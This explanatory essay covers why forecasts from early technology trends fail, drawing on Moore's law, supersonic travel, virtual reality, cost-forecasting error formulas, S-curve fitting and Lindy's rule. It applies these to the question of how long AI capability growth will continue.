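# Why forecasts from early technology trends fail, and what Moore's law, supersonic travel and virtual reality suggest about AI

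## The argument and the terms it uses

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a technology by fitting a curve to several years of measurements and extending it to predict later ones. The extended curve is called a trend line. Forecasters have drawn trend lines for the speed of aircraft, the number of components on a chip, the spread of solar power and, more recently, the abilities of AI systems. Some of these lines held for decades and others failed badly, but the two kinds can look much the same when they are new.

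Two trend lines from the 1960s show this. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least ten years. Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, had drawn the line through just five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's short history of the forecast, *1965*.

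A forecaster of aircraft speed had a similar handful of data points. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine (1961) listed them in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*: 30 miles an hour in 1903, 200 in the 1920s, 500 in the late 1930s, the speed of sound in 1947 and twice the speed of sound a few years later. Speed had doubled roughly every nine years. At that pace, aircraft would reach orbital speed, about 17,500 miles an hour, before 1990.

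Chips roughly followed Moore's forecast. He slowed it in 1975 to a doubling every two years, and manufacturers stayed near that rate for decades. The trend in aircraft speed did not continue. The airspeed record is about 2,200 miles an hour, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on AI forecasting by the blogger Scott Alexander. The fastest airliners cruise at about 570, and AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* found that their cruising speeds had barely changed in 45 years.

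In 1965, probably no one could have told from the data points alone which of the two trends would continue. Each series covered about five doublings. If anything, the aircraft series looked safer to extrapolate, since it spanned half a century and Moore's spanned five years.

People who argue about AI keep returning to three cases of this kind:

- **Transistors.** Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling carried chips from a few dozen components to more than a billion. Many people now use the name loosely, for any steady exponential improvement in a technology.
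- **Supersonic passenger travel.** In an undated paper from the early days of the idea, Romberg, of the Boeing Airplane Company, expected supersonic airliners to carry most long-haul traffic. Concorde, the British-French airliner, did fly at twice the speed of sound, but it left service in 2003 without a successor.
- **Consumer virtual reality.** Several large companies began selling head-worn displays to households in the mid-2010s. The headsets became better and cheaper, and people still bought far fewer of them than market analysts had forecast.

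### The argument in steps

The cases usually serve an argument with this shape:

1. A short run of early measurements fits several different curves about equally well. The next two sections test this claim, with the arithmetic of line fitting and of growth that levels off.
2. Technologies whose early measurements looked alike went on to follow different curves. The histories of transistors, supersonic travel and virtual reality test this one.
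3. So an early trend in AI capability, taken alone, leaves the outcome very uncertain. The later sections, on AI measurements, on the forces behind AI progress and on the record of past forecasts, test whether the conclusion follows and how much it matters.

The claim about curve fitting is the least controversial part of the argument. *Technological forecasting*, an article on the forum LessWrong, treats it as fact that exponential growth looks the same as the early stage of growth that later flattens. There are also other models to consider, and Murthy and Staib (1984) evaluated eight for the aircraft series alone in *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes*.

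Anyone can pick three cases to suit a conclusion, so the historical claim needs more. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, provides a somewhat wider sample of 11 long data series, including locomotive pulling power, bridge spans and the energy of particle accelerators. The series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21. These averages are rough, because AI Impacts identified the plateaus by looking for visible changes in the graphs, without statistical analysis. The spread is more informative, because periods of progress ran from 5 years to 78. Accelerator energy slowed twice but never stopped rising. Someone who knows only that a technology has improved for seven years can't say much about how long its progress will last.

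Most of the disagreement is over the word "alone" in the conclusion. Hardly anyone forecasts AI from a trend line alone. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes two common methods: extrapolating from past capabilities, and reasoning from first principles about factors such as the resources the human brain uses and the training data available in different fields. If the second method works, it can narrow the uncertainty that the trend line leaves. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an epidemic. Early case numbers do not show when the epidemic will peak, but a forecaster who also knows how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it can make a decent estimate.

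The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini points out in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that physics explains why a hot air balloon will never reach the Moon, but nobody has a comparable law for language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. He suspects that some fundamental limit exists but admits he has no idea what it is. Without a known limit, sceptics cannot say where progress will stop, nor can optimists rule out that it will stop soon.

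In the conclusion, "very uncertain" means that growth could be faster or slower than the trend line predicts, not that it will probably be disappointing.

### Curves and scales

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. Its doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double, and on a true exponential that time never changes. If a quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time d, then after a time t it has reached

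N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Growth of 41% a year, for example, gives a doubling time of two years, the pace of Moore's law after 1975.

On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve stays near the bottom for a long time and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to read. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent multiplication by equal amounts, so the gap between 1 and 10 is the same as the gap between 10 and 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and the line's slope gives the doubling time. The line bends downward if growth is slower than exponential and upward if it is faster.

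An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. For a ceiling C, the formula is

N(t) = C / (1 + (C/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

Here d is the doubling time at the start. The inflection point is when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, and on a logistic curve it comes at half the ceiling.

The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and at first double every year. One grows exponentially, and the other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

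| Year | Exponential growth | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 6% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 94% |

The two columns differ by less than 2% for the first four years, a gap that ordinary measurement error can hide. By year 14, one quantity is about 17 times the other.

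The inflection point in the table falls at about year 10, but growth stops being exponential well before then. In year 8 the S-curve is already a fifth below the exponential, yet it is still adding more each year than the year before. By the inflection point, the doubling time has risen from one year to two. A technology can therefore fall behind its exponential trend line while its absolute progress is still speeding up, so showing that growth is no longer exponential does not show that the inflection point has passed.

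Real technologies often follow several S-curves in a row. Stine noticed this in the history of transport. The horse, the ship and the train each brought a steep rise in speed that flattened as that form of transport neared its practical limit, and then a new one started another rise. Together, these S-curves formed a line that bent upward even on a logarithmic scale. Nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, as Carlini remarks, but computers kept improving because engineers replaced the tubes with transistors. Each limit applies to one way of doing a thing, so the limits of the current design don't show that a trend will end. But nobody can be sure that the next design will arrive on time, or at all.

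### Performance, cost and adoption

Forecasts of technology concern at least three quantities, so whether a technology kept improving has no single answer. Technical performance is what a device can do, such as how fast an aircraft flies. Cost is what people pay for a given level of performance. Adoption is how many people or firms use the technology. One of these can stall while another keeps improving, and a forecaster with data on one may end up making a claim about another.

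Airliners are the clearest example. Their speed stalled, but they became "far more fuel efficient, safer and cheaper to operate", according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024). A 1960s forecaster who extrapolated speed would have been wrong about the following decades, but extrapolating fuel use might have worked fairly well. Concorde's engineers delivered the performance, but Romberg's forecast of traffic, and therefore of adoption, failed. Virtual reality headsets improved in performance and cost, but their adoption was still disappointing.

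Moore's line is unusual because it tied performance to cost from the start. Moore plotted the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest to make. Manufacturers who followed the line therefore got more and cheaper components, which gave them a reason to continue that builders of faster airliners lacked.

Whether a technology has stalled can also depend on which measure of performance is used. Chip makers stopped raising clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, in the 2000s, but the number of transistors per chip kept climbing. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in June 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that further increases in clock speed had become too costly and mostly pointless, because the processor was no longer what limited computers' performance.

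Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with AI. Research on scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and computing power to its performance, found very smooth trends. But AI as Normal Technology stresses that these trends describe how well a model predicts the next word of a text, whereas most users care about what the model can do for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also judged in 2024 that cost, more than capability, was holding back adoption. Carlini describes a possible future in which capability levels off while models get cheaper and faster and companies build them into more products. In that future, a forecast of AI capability could fail badly even if a forecast of AI use came true.

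### Expecting too much and expecting too little

A trend forecast can fail because the forecaster wrongly expected growth to continue or wrongly expected it to stop. Forecasters made both errors within a few years of each other in the early space age.

By Stine's account, officers at the US Air Force's research office drew a trend line for vehicle speed in 1953 and concluded that something would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Stine then extended the same curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", adding that this might prove too conservative. The curve had given an accurate forecast four years ahead, but this one, two decades ahead, was completely wrong.

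Over the same period many experts expected far too little. The editor's introduction to Stine's essay cites a forecast that I. M. Levitt, a planetarium director and space travel enthusiast, published shortly after Sputnik. Levitt predicted a person in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. These happened in 1961 and 1969. The engineer F. H. Clauser (1967), in a passage reprinted under the title *Conservatives*, thought engineers normally make this mistake. Clauser wrote that they know the problems in front of them so well that they imagine a natural barrier just ahead where progress must flatten. One of Clauser's examples was aircraft speed, which did flatten shortly after the passage was published. The general observation may still be sound. Astral Codex Ten describes how forecasters expected solar power installations to level off year after year, while installations kept growing.

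People disagree about AI in the same way. Some, including Alexander, expect the trend to continue. They grant that every exponential ends eventually, but argue that AI capability has grown steadily for years, as in the well-known trend line from the research organisation METR, and that anyone who predicts an early end should say what will cause it. Others expect the trend to level off, or distrust the line altogether. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they argue that a trend line does not show when it is about to flatten, and that the end may come from a shortage of data or a business decision that no graph of past progress could reveal.

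## How a trend line is fitted and how fast its errors grow

Moore drew his line through five points and extended it ten years. A line drawn this way includes no estimate of its likely error, which makes it hard to tell whether a later miss was bad luck, a bad method or a real change in the technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived such an estimate from a simple model and checked it against the records of 53 technologies. They use "Moore's law" loosely and apply it to falling costs. Nearly all their data are costs or prices, so the results may not carry over to performance or adoption.

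### Two models of the same line

Both models below work with the natural logarithm of cost, written y. The usual method is regression on time:

y(t) = y₀ + μt + noise

Here μ is the yearly change in log cost, or drift, and it is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The forecaster picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared distances to the data points. In this model, each year's noise affects only that year, so if a shortage doubles the price of a chemical, the forecaster still expects the price to return to the old line a year later.

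Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + noise

Each year's cost now starts from the previous year's, changes by the usual percentage and is then shifted by a random shock. It has no tendency to return to the old line. After the shortage, the forecaster expects the usual percentage decline from the doubled price, so the forecast for every later year is twice what it was before the shortage.

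The slope is also estimated differently. Under the random walk, the best estimate of the drift is the average of the past yearly changes, which depends only on the first and last data points because the values in between cancel out. If shocks never fade, those middle points add no information about the slope, but they do help to estimate how large the shocks are.

Under the regression model, someone who knew the true line could forecast twenty years ahead as accurately as one year ahead, which is implausible for any technology. Under the random walk, errors grow with the forecast span even for someone who knows the drift exactly. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk also forecast better on average, especially over short spans. They could not choose between the models with a direct statistical test because many of their series have only 15 or 20 points.

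### The error formula

Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes in log cost and looks τ years ahead. The central forecast is the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. This forecast can be wrong for two reasons.

One source of forecast error is the new shock that will arrive in each of the τ years ahead. The standard deviation of these shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to τK².

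The other source of error is that the estimated drift is slightly off. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², so this error adds τ²K²/m to the variance of the forecast.

Past shocks cause the error in the slope and future shocks cause the rest, so the two errors are independent and their variances add as well. The variance of the whole forecast error is K²A, where

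A = τ + τ²/m

A typical error is therefore about K√A. Accumulated shocks alone would make it grow with the square root of the span, but the error from a wrong slope grows in proportion to the span. The two terms in A are equal when τ = m, so slope error is the larger one when the forecast span is longer than the period the data cover. More data would reduce only the slope term. With five yearly changes and a ten-year span, shocks contribute 10 to A and the slope contributes 20.

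The forecaster also has to estimate K, and a volatile technology can change steadily for five years by chance. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution when there are few data points. With m = 5, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the central forecast, compared with 1.96 under a normal distribution.

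### An example with transistors

Farmer and Lafond's data for transistors cover 38 years. The drift in log cost is −0.50 a year, so the cost fell about 39% annually, and the volatility is 0.24. The central forecast for ten years ahead is that log cost falls by 5, which divides the cost by about 148.

With five yearly changes, A is 30. The 95% interval extends 2.78 × 0.24 × √30 ≈ 3.65 either way in logarithms, a factor of about 38, so transistors could end up anywhere from 4 to 5,700 times cheaper. With thirty yearly changes, A falls to 13.3 and the factor to about 6, and the range narrows to between 25 and 890 times cheaper.

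| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% interval, m = 5 | 95% interval, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times cheaper | factor of 2.1 either way | factor of 1.6 either way |
| 5 | 12 times cheaper | factor of 8 | factor of 3.3 |
| 10 | 148 times cheaper | factor of 38 | factor of 6 |
| 20 | 22,000 times cheaper | factor of 780 | factor of 17 |

The forecaster with m = 5 is in roughly Moore's position in 1965, although Moore plotted components per chip, not cost. They could be fairly confident that transistors would get much cheaper, but could say very little about how much cheaper.

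The example makes forecasting look easier than it is in two ways. It uses the drift and volatility from the full 38-year record, which someone with five yearly changes would not have had. It also treats each shock as independent of the one before. In most of these technologies, a better-than-usual year tends to follow another, a pattern called autocorrelation. At the strength that best matches Farmer and Lafond's tests, autocorrelation widens the m = 30 interval from a factor of 6 to about 11.

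Transistors were also unusually steady for something that improved so fast. Across the 53 technologies, faster improvers strongly tended to be more volatile, which makes their trend lines less precise. The line fitted to this pattern gives a volatility of about 0.40 for a technology with the transistor's drift. That would raise the factor of 6 to about 20, even without autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

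### Testing the formula on the past

Hindcasting means testing a forecasting method at past dates, using only the data available then. Farmer and Lafond did this at every date their records allowed, forecasting up to 20 years ahead. They based each forecast on five yearly changes, which made the forecasts poor but gave them many to test, 6,391 in all. Most of the technologies were industrial chemicals, and the rest included computer hardware, energy sources, household appliances, DNA sequencing, milk and beer.

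The errors grew with the forecast span at about the rate the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. With autocorrelation added to the model, predicted and actual errors agreed closely at almost every span from one year to twenty.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose the strength of the autocorrelation to make the errors match. They needed a value of 0.63, where 0 means none. The average they measured in the individual series was only about 0.25, and with that value the model failed their test of how the errors were distributed. But they had only one number to adjust and 20 spans to match, so agreement was not guaranteed. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

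The 6,391 forecasts are not independent tests, because they overlap heavily. Long records also supply far more forecasts than short ones. The 79-year record for American milk accounts for about 1,270 under Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference.

More encouragingly, longer histories gave more accurate forecasts. Raising m from 4 to 16 reduced errors by about as much as it should if each technology's drift stays constant. If drifts changed often, short histories would have produced better forecasts, because old data would have been misleading. Over the longest spans, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there was no statistically significant bias up to 11 years ahead.

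### The technologies that were left out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies. Before the test, they dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, explaining that they were interested in technologies that are improving. The 13 included nuclear power, crude oil, gas pipelines, cane sugar and Brazilian ethanol.

This is reasonable for forecasting a technology with a long record of getting cheaper, but Farmer and Lafond judged improvement over the full record, including years that a forecaster at the time had not yet seen. In their data, the cost of nuclear power rose by about 14% a year over 20 years, yet they note that American forecasts of that cost were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The forecasters did not know that nuclear power belonged on the excluded list.

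Putting the 13 excluded technologies back might not harm the error formula much. A random walk with no drift describes a price without a trend well, and the price of coal over the past 150 years is consistent with one. But excluding them does distort the estimate of how often a technology that improved for its first five or six years went on improving, which is what people want to know when they look at a young trend. Removing half of the remaining technologies at random gave nearly the same results, but those were all improving, so this check doesn't test the effect of excluding the 13.

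The data had already gone through a round of selection before Farmer and Lafond started. Most of the records come from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, whose compilers mainly used whatever published data was available. People rarely publish decades of cost data on a product that failed. The 66 technologies include no aircraft or headsets. Farmer and Lafond conclude that trends do break, but not badly or often enough to make forecasting hopeless. Their data support this for technologies that improved over the long run, but for a technology a few years old, the true intervals are probably wider than the formula gives.

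### Wright's law

A trend line in time treats progress as something that arrives with the calendar. The main alternative goes back to a study of aircraft manufacturing that Wright published in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Early studies put the fall at about 20% per doubling. With x as the logarithm of cumulative production, the law is

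y = y₀ + ωx

where ω is negative and takes the place of the drift.

The two laws differ most when sales stop growing. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling of its cumulative total takes twice as long as the one before. Yearly progress therefore slows under Wright's law but continues at the same rate under Moore's law.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 of the same 53 technologies. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by supplying the true future production, which no real forecaster would know, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

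The reason is that production of these technologies mostly grew exponentially, which makes the laws nearly the same. For example, the cumulative production of transistors doubled about every 14 months, and their cost fell by about 44% with each doubling, or 39% per year. Forecasts based on either rate are practically identical as long as production keeps growing at that pace. Uneven sales make little difference to this, because cumulative production smooths out the good and bad years. To tell the laws apart, a researcher needs a technology whose production varied widely, and the dataset has few of those.

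The distinction matters more to governments and investors than to forecasters. A subsidy for early buyers can speed up progress if making more units causes costs to fall, but if progress comes from elsewhere, the subsidy only buys expensive units sooner. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal link. Falling prices also raise sales, which would produce the same correlation. The researchers also admit that their sample is probably strongly biased, since it comes from the literature on these curves.

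### Recent tests

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, say it is still an open question which law is better. They cite a study of the Second World War, when military demand pushed up production. The study found evidence that extra demand lowered prices, but also that a plain exponential trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law.

Solar power may eventually provide a better test of the two laws, because its production cannot keep growing at the present rate for long. Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast for 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower growth in installations. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, so the outcome might not show which law forecasts better.

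They report that actual costs have typically stayed within the 95% intervals of earlier renewable energy forecasts made with Farmer and Lafond's method. They also ran a new hindcast for wind turbines, fitting Wright's law to five years of data at a time, and found that the stated uncertainty was about right. This support is useful but limited, because it comes from a few energy technologies, including solar power, which is one of the great successes among cost trends.

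Other tests compare the laws with alternative methods. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of both laws with expert judgment across six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts tended to err in the opposite direction, so there is no sign of a consistent bias that a forecaster could subtract. The review also covers a test by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted several curves to processor transistor counts up to 2014 and forecast the next four years. A Lotka–Volterra model, a type of equation that biologists use for interacting species, was more accurate than Moore's law. But the test covered only four years and one technology, so the result may not hold for longer forecasts or other technologies.

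Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the trend in the total cost of wind power combines two different trends. The price of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980. The other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen, possibly because larger turbines are harder to put up. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. They expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35.

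This can happen without a problem with the turbines or a new obstacle, because the floor was there from the beginning. It had little effect on the total cost while turbines were expensive. Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law includes such a floor, so a forecaster who fits either one to the total cost will get a central forecast that falls forever. The error formula leaves out the possibility that the drift will fade, because it measures only how far costs may stray from a constant drift. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparable method for technologies that follow an S-curve, but forecasters need a reason to expect an S-curve before they use it.

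## Why early data cannot show where growth will level off

A forecaster who expects growth to flatten can fit an S-curve, which, unlike an exponential, gives a ceiling and a date for the inflection point. But if the data stop before the inflection point, the estimated ceiling is close to a guess, even if the technology does follow an S-curve.

### How little the ceiling matters at first

The logistic curve is the solution of this equation:

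dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/L)

The left side is the speed at which y grows. On the right, r is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling, written as C in the first section's formula. The bracket is the damping term. It is the fraction of the ceiling still unused, and it falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as y climbs. Without it, the equation would describe exponential growth, where speed is proportional to y.

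In a simple epidemic, y is the number of people who have caught the disease and L is the total number who can catch it. Early on, almost everyone an infected person meets is still susceptible. Once y reaches half of L, half of those meetings are with people who have already had the disease, so growth per infected person has halved.

A forecaster can learn about the ceiling, L, only through the damping term, which barely changes while y is small. When y is 1% of L, the proportional growth rate is 99% of its initial value. If L were ten times higher, the rate at the same y would be 99.9%.

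Suppose a quantity starts at 1, and the forecaster measures it until a pure exponential would have reached 5, a little over two doublings. At that point a logistic curve with ceiling L has reached 5L/(L + 4), which is 4.81 for a ceiling of 100 and 4.98 for a ceiling of 1,000. Measurement errors of 10% hide this difference, even though one ceiling is ten times the other. Only a very low ceiling would stand out, such as 10, which would have held the quantity down to 3.57.

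Even that assumes the forecaster knows r, but forecasters normally have to estimate it from the same data. An exponential that grows 2.4% more slowly stays within 1% of the curve with the ceiling of 100 throughout, so the only evidence of a ceiling is a very slight bend. By a rough calculation, detecting the bend would take about 8,000 measurements with independent errors of 10%, or about 80 with errors of 1%. Detecting even the ceiling of 10 would take well over a hundred measurements with errors of 10%, and Moore had only five measurements.

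Growth need not slow in the way the logistic formula describes, either. On some S-curves, it could be exponential until the technology reached half its ceiling, and slow only after that. Even perfect measurements from the first half would then give no information about the ceiling. This can happen when the slowdown and the growth have different causes. The first buyers of a new gadget are mostly enthusiasts, and their numbers can grow quickly whether or not anyone else wants one.

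### Fitting the curve anyway

S-curves, also called sigmoids, often fit past data very well. But Sandberg and colleagues found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that these curves forecast poorly unless the data already cover both sides of the inflection point. Data from the growth phase contain little information about the damping that later slows growth, and data from the late phase contain little about the earlier growth.

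In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), the mathematician John D. Cook simulated 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added small random errors and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software failed to find an answer when the points covered only the first 12% of the rise, and failed again when they extended to the inflection point. When the points reached 88% of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 over repeated trials, so some fits predicted that a nearly finished process would almost double. At 95% of the ceiling, the range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18.

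Cook's errors were the same size everywhere, so they swamped the earliest points, where the curve is below 0.01. In many real series, errors are smaller when the quantity being measured is smaller, so early data may be somewhat more useful than this exercise suggests. But more early data would not help much. One of Cook's readers repeated the exercise with 10,000 early points and could estimate the growth rate precisely but still not the ceiling. A forecaster who refits the curve as each noisy point comes in will typically see the estimated ceiling jump around throughout the exponential phase and settle only when the data start to level off.

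*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives a more optimistic estimate, based on 40,000 simulated fits. If the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling is ±20% with 95% confidence. That would be accurate enough for many purposes, but the forecaster first has to know that the data cover half of the curve, and disagreements about a young technology are usually about how much of the curve the data cover. Modis also wants a reason to expect an S-curve, such as something that multiplies while competing for a limited resource.

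Modis warns that curve-fitting programs tend to flatten the curve too early and set the ceiling too low. He compensates by weighting the data in several ways and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable, but his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. A bias like this can make growth seem about to slow wherever the data stop.

Part of the explanation may be that an S-curve can bend below an exponential but never above it. If the last few points are low by chance, they look like the start of the slowdown, and the fitted ceiling is only slightly above them. If they are high by chance, no ceiling fits and the estimate increases without limit, which is probably why Cook's software stopped without a result.

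People make the same mistake when they forecast without software. Astral Codex Ten describes how the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates in some countries would level off, while the rates kept falling at the same pace. The solar forecasts in the first section went wrong in a similar way. Forecasters who know that a trend must end at some point seem inclined to assume that it is ending now.

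The best remedy is information from outside the series. A forecaster might take the growth rate from similar cases. Sometimes the ceiling is known as well. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are in the population.

Even a rough estimate of the ceiling helps a lot in predicting when growth will level off. On a logistic curve that starts at 1, the inflection point comes after 6.6 of the initial doubling times if the ceiling is 100, and after 10 if it is 1,000. A tenfold error in the ceiling therefore shifts the inflection point by only 3.3 doubling times. For something that doubles every two years, as transistor counts did, that is less than seven years.

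### One S-curve after another

Stine noticed that in transport, a new S-curve tended to begin when the last one flattened. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found the same pattern in chips. They measured transistors per square millimetre in the densest chip that Fairchild, and later Intel, produced each year from 1959 to 2013. They used density rather than transistors per chip because a manufacturer can also fit more transistors on a chip by making it bigger.

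The density rose in six waves. In each, it increased at least tenfold in about six years, then barely changed for at least three. Burg and Ausubel link most of the waves to a new technique. The first began with the planar transistor of 1959, which manufacturers could print onto silicon. The last may have come from lithography with deep ultraviolet light, which prints finer patterns.

A tenfold increase every nine years is a doubling every 33 months, which is also the doubling time Burg and Ausubel get by fitting a single exponential to the years since 1973. Density has grown at roughly that rate over the long run, but rarely over a span of a few years. During a wave, it doubled about every 22 months, and a forecaster who extended that pace would have greatly overestimated later density. In the flat years after any of the first five waves, a forecaster could have wrongly announced the end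 of miniaturization.

Burg and Ausubel identified the six waves with an algorithm that looks for steep rises followed by flat stretches, and it would find some in most bumpy data. Six S-curves also have 18 adjustable parameters, for a series with at most one point a year. The six-wave model still did better than a simple exponential on a statistical test that penalizes extra parameters. But some of the steps may reflect Intel's product launches more than limits on what anyone could manufacture.

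*The real cost of sequencing* (2016) describes several decades-long exponential trends, including the storage density of hard drives, as the sum of many S-curves. The total looks exponential as long as new technologies arrive in time to replace those that are leveling off.

A graph of total growth gives little warning of whether a new process will take over from the old one. Modis calculates that the handover is smoothest when the new process is about 3% complete and the old one about 90%. At that point the new process contributes almost nothing to the total, so a forecaster would have to look for it in laboratories. According to Astral Codex Ten, aircraft makers went from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, and then the speed record stood because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step.

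AI has had several new methods too. Those listed in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another of Alexander's essays, include the transformer in 2017, which is the network design behind today's language models, training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024, when models began to work through a problem in steps before answering. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) interprets reasoning as a second rise on top of base models that had already levelled off. A later section examines this claim.

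### Lindy's rule

Someone who knows nothing about how chips work could still estimate the chance of a seventh wave from the number of past replacements. Six waves required five replacements, and all five arrived. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the odds for a similar case, an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. If every mix is equally likely beforehand and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). Counting each replacement as a white draw makes n equal to 5, so the chance that no new wave follows the sixth is one in seven.

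Lindy's rule applies similar reasoning to time. It is the assumption that a trend of unknown cause has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it from a story about comedians' careers, set in a New York deli called Lindy's.

The simplest derivation assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let T be the trend's age. If it ends within t more years, its total life is at most T + t, which means that at least T/(T + t) of its life is already over. When every fraction is equally likely, the chance of this is

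1 − T/(T + t)

Setting t equal to T gives one half, which is Lindy's rule.

In May 2026, Alexander applied the formula to AI. He dated the trend from 2019, the usual start of the scaling era, so it was seven years old and had a 22% chance of ending within two years. Alexander would rather forecast AI from its causes, and offers the 22% as a default for people who distrust models of those causes and regard AI as a complete mystery.

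The figure depends heavily on the starting date. The table applies the same formula to 2019 and to other reasonable dates.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Even odds of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 2042 |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| The scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 33% | 2030 |
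| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% | early 2028 |

By December 2026, the two-year chance in the last row would have dropped to 47%, simply because the trend had lasted another seven months.

Which row is right depends on what the forecast is about. A forecast about a particular method, such as reasoning, should count from when that method began, while a forecast about AI capability in general should use an earlier date. Alexander counts from "the last change" in the trend, which makes 2019 hard to defend for some purposes. If reasoning models altered the pace of progress, the last change was in 2024.

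Alexander's rule predicts when a trend will change shape, including by speeding up, so its percentages are not the chance of a plateau. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate sharply by 2028 could still accept the 54% figure.

Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but under this formula seven years is the median remaining life, and the mean is infinite. Ord points out that the median and the mean cannot both equal the trend's age, so anyone who uses the rule has to pick one. If the mean equals the age T, the chance of the trend ending within t years is 1 − (T/(T + t))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, compared with 22% if the median equals the age. Ord also discusses a model in which a thing's health wanders at random until it hits zero, which puts the chance at 12%.

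### Is the present a random moment?

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the random-moment argument in 1993 and has defended it since. Its formula implies a 95% chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports several tests of this range. Gott had applied it to the 44 plays and musicals running in New York at the time, and all 40 that had since closed did so within it. The range also held for 94.55% of 313 world leaders who were in power on the same day.

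These results provide weaker support than they seem to, because the range is very wide. For a seven-year-old trend, it runs from about two months to 273 years. In a 2000 critique, the physicist Carlton Caves objected that anyone could write down a similarly wide interval and claim the same success. Predictions nearer the middle, such as the 22%, are the interesting ones.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes a test, using dogs, of Gott's formula for predicting how long something will last from its current age. Colleagues gave Caves the ages of 24 pet dogs, six of which were over ten years old. Gott's formula gave each of those six an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs were dead.

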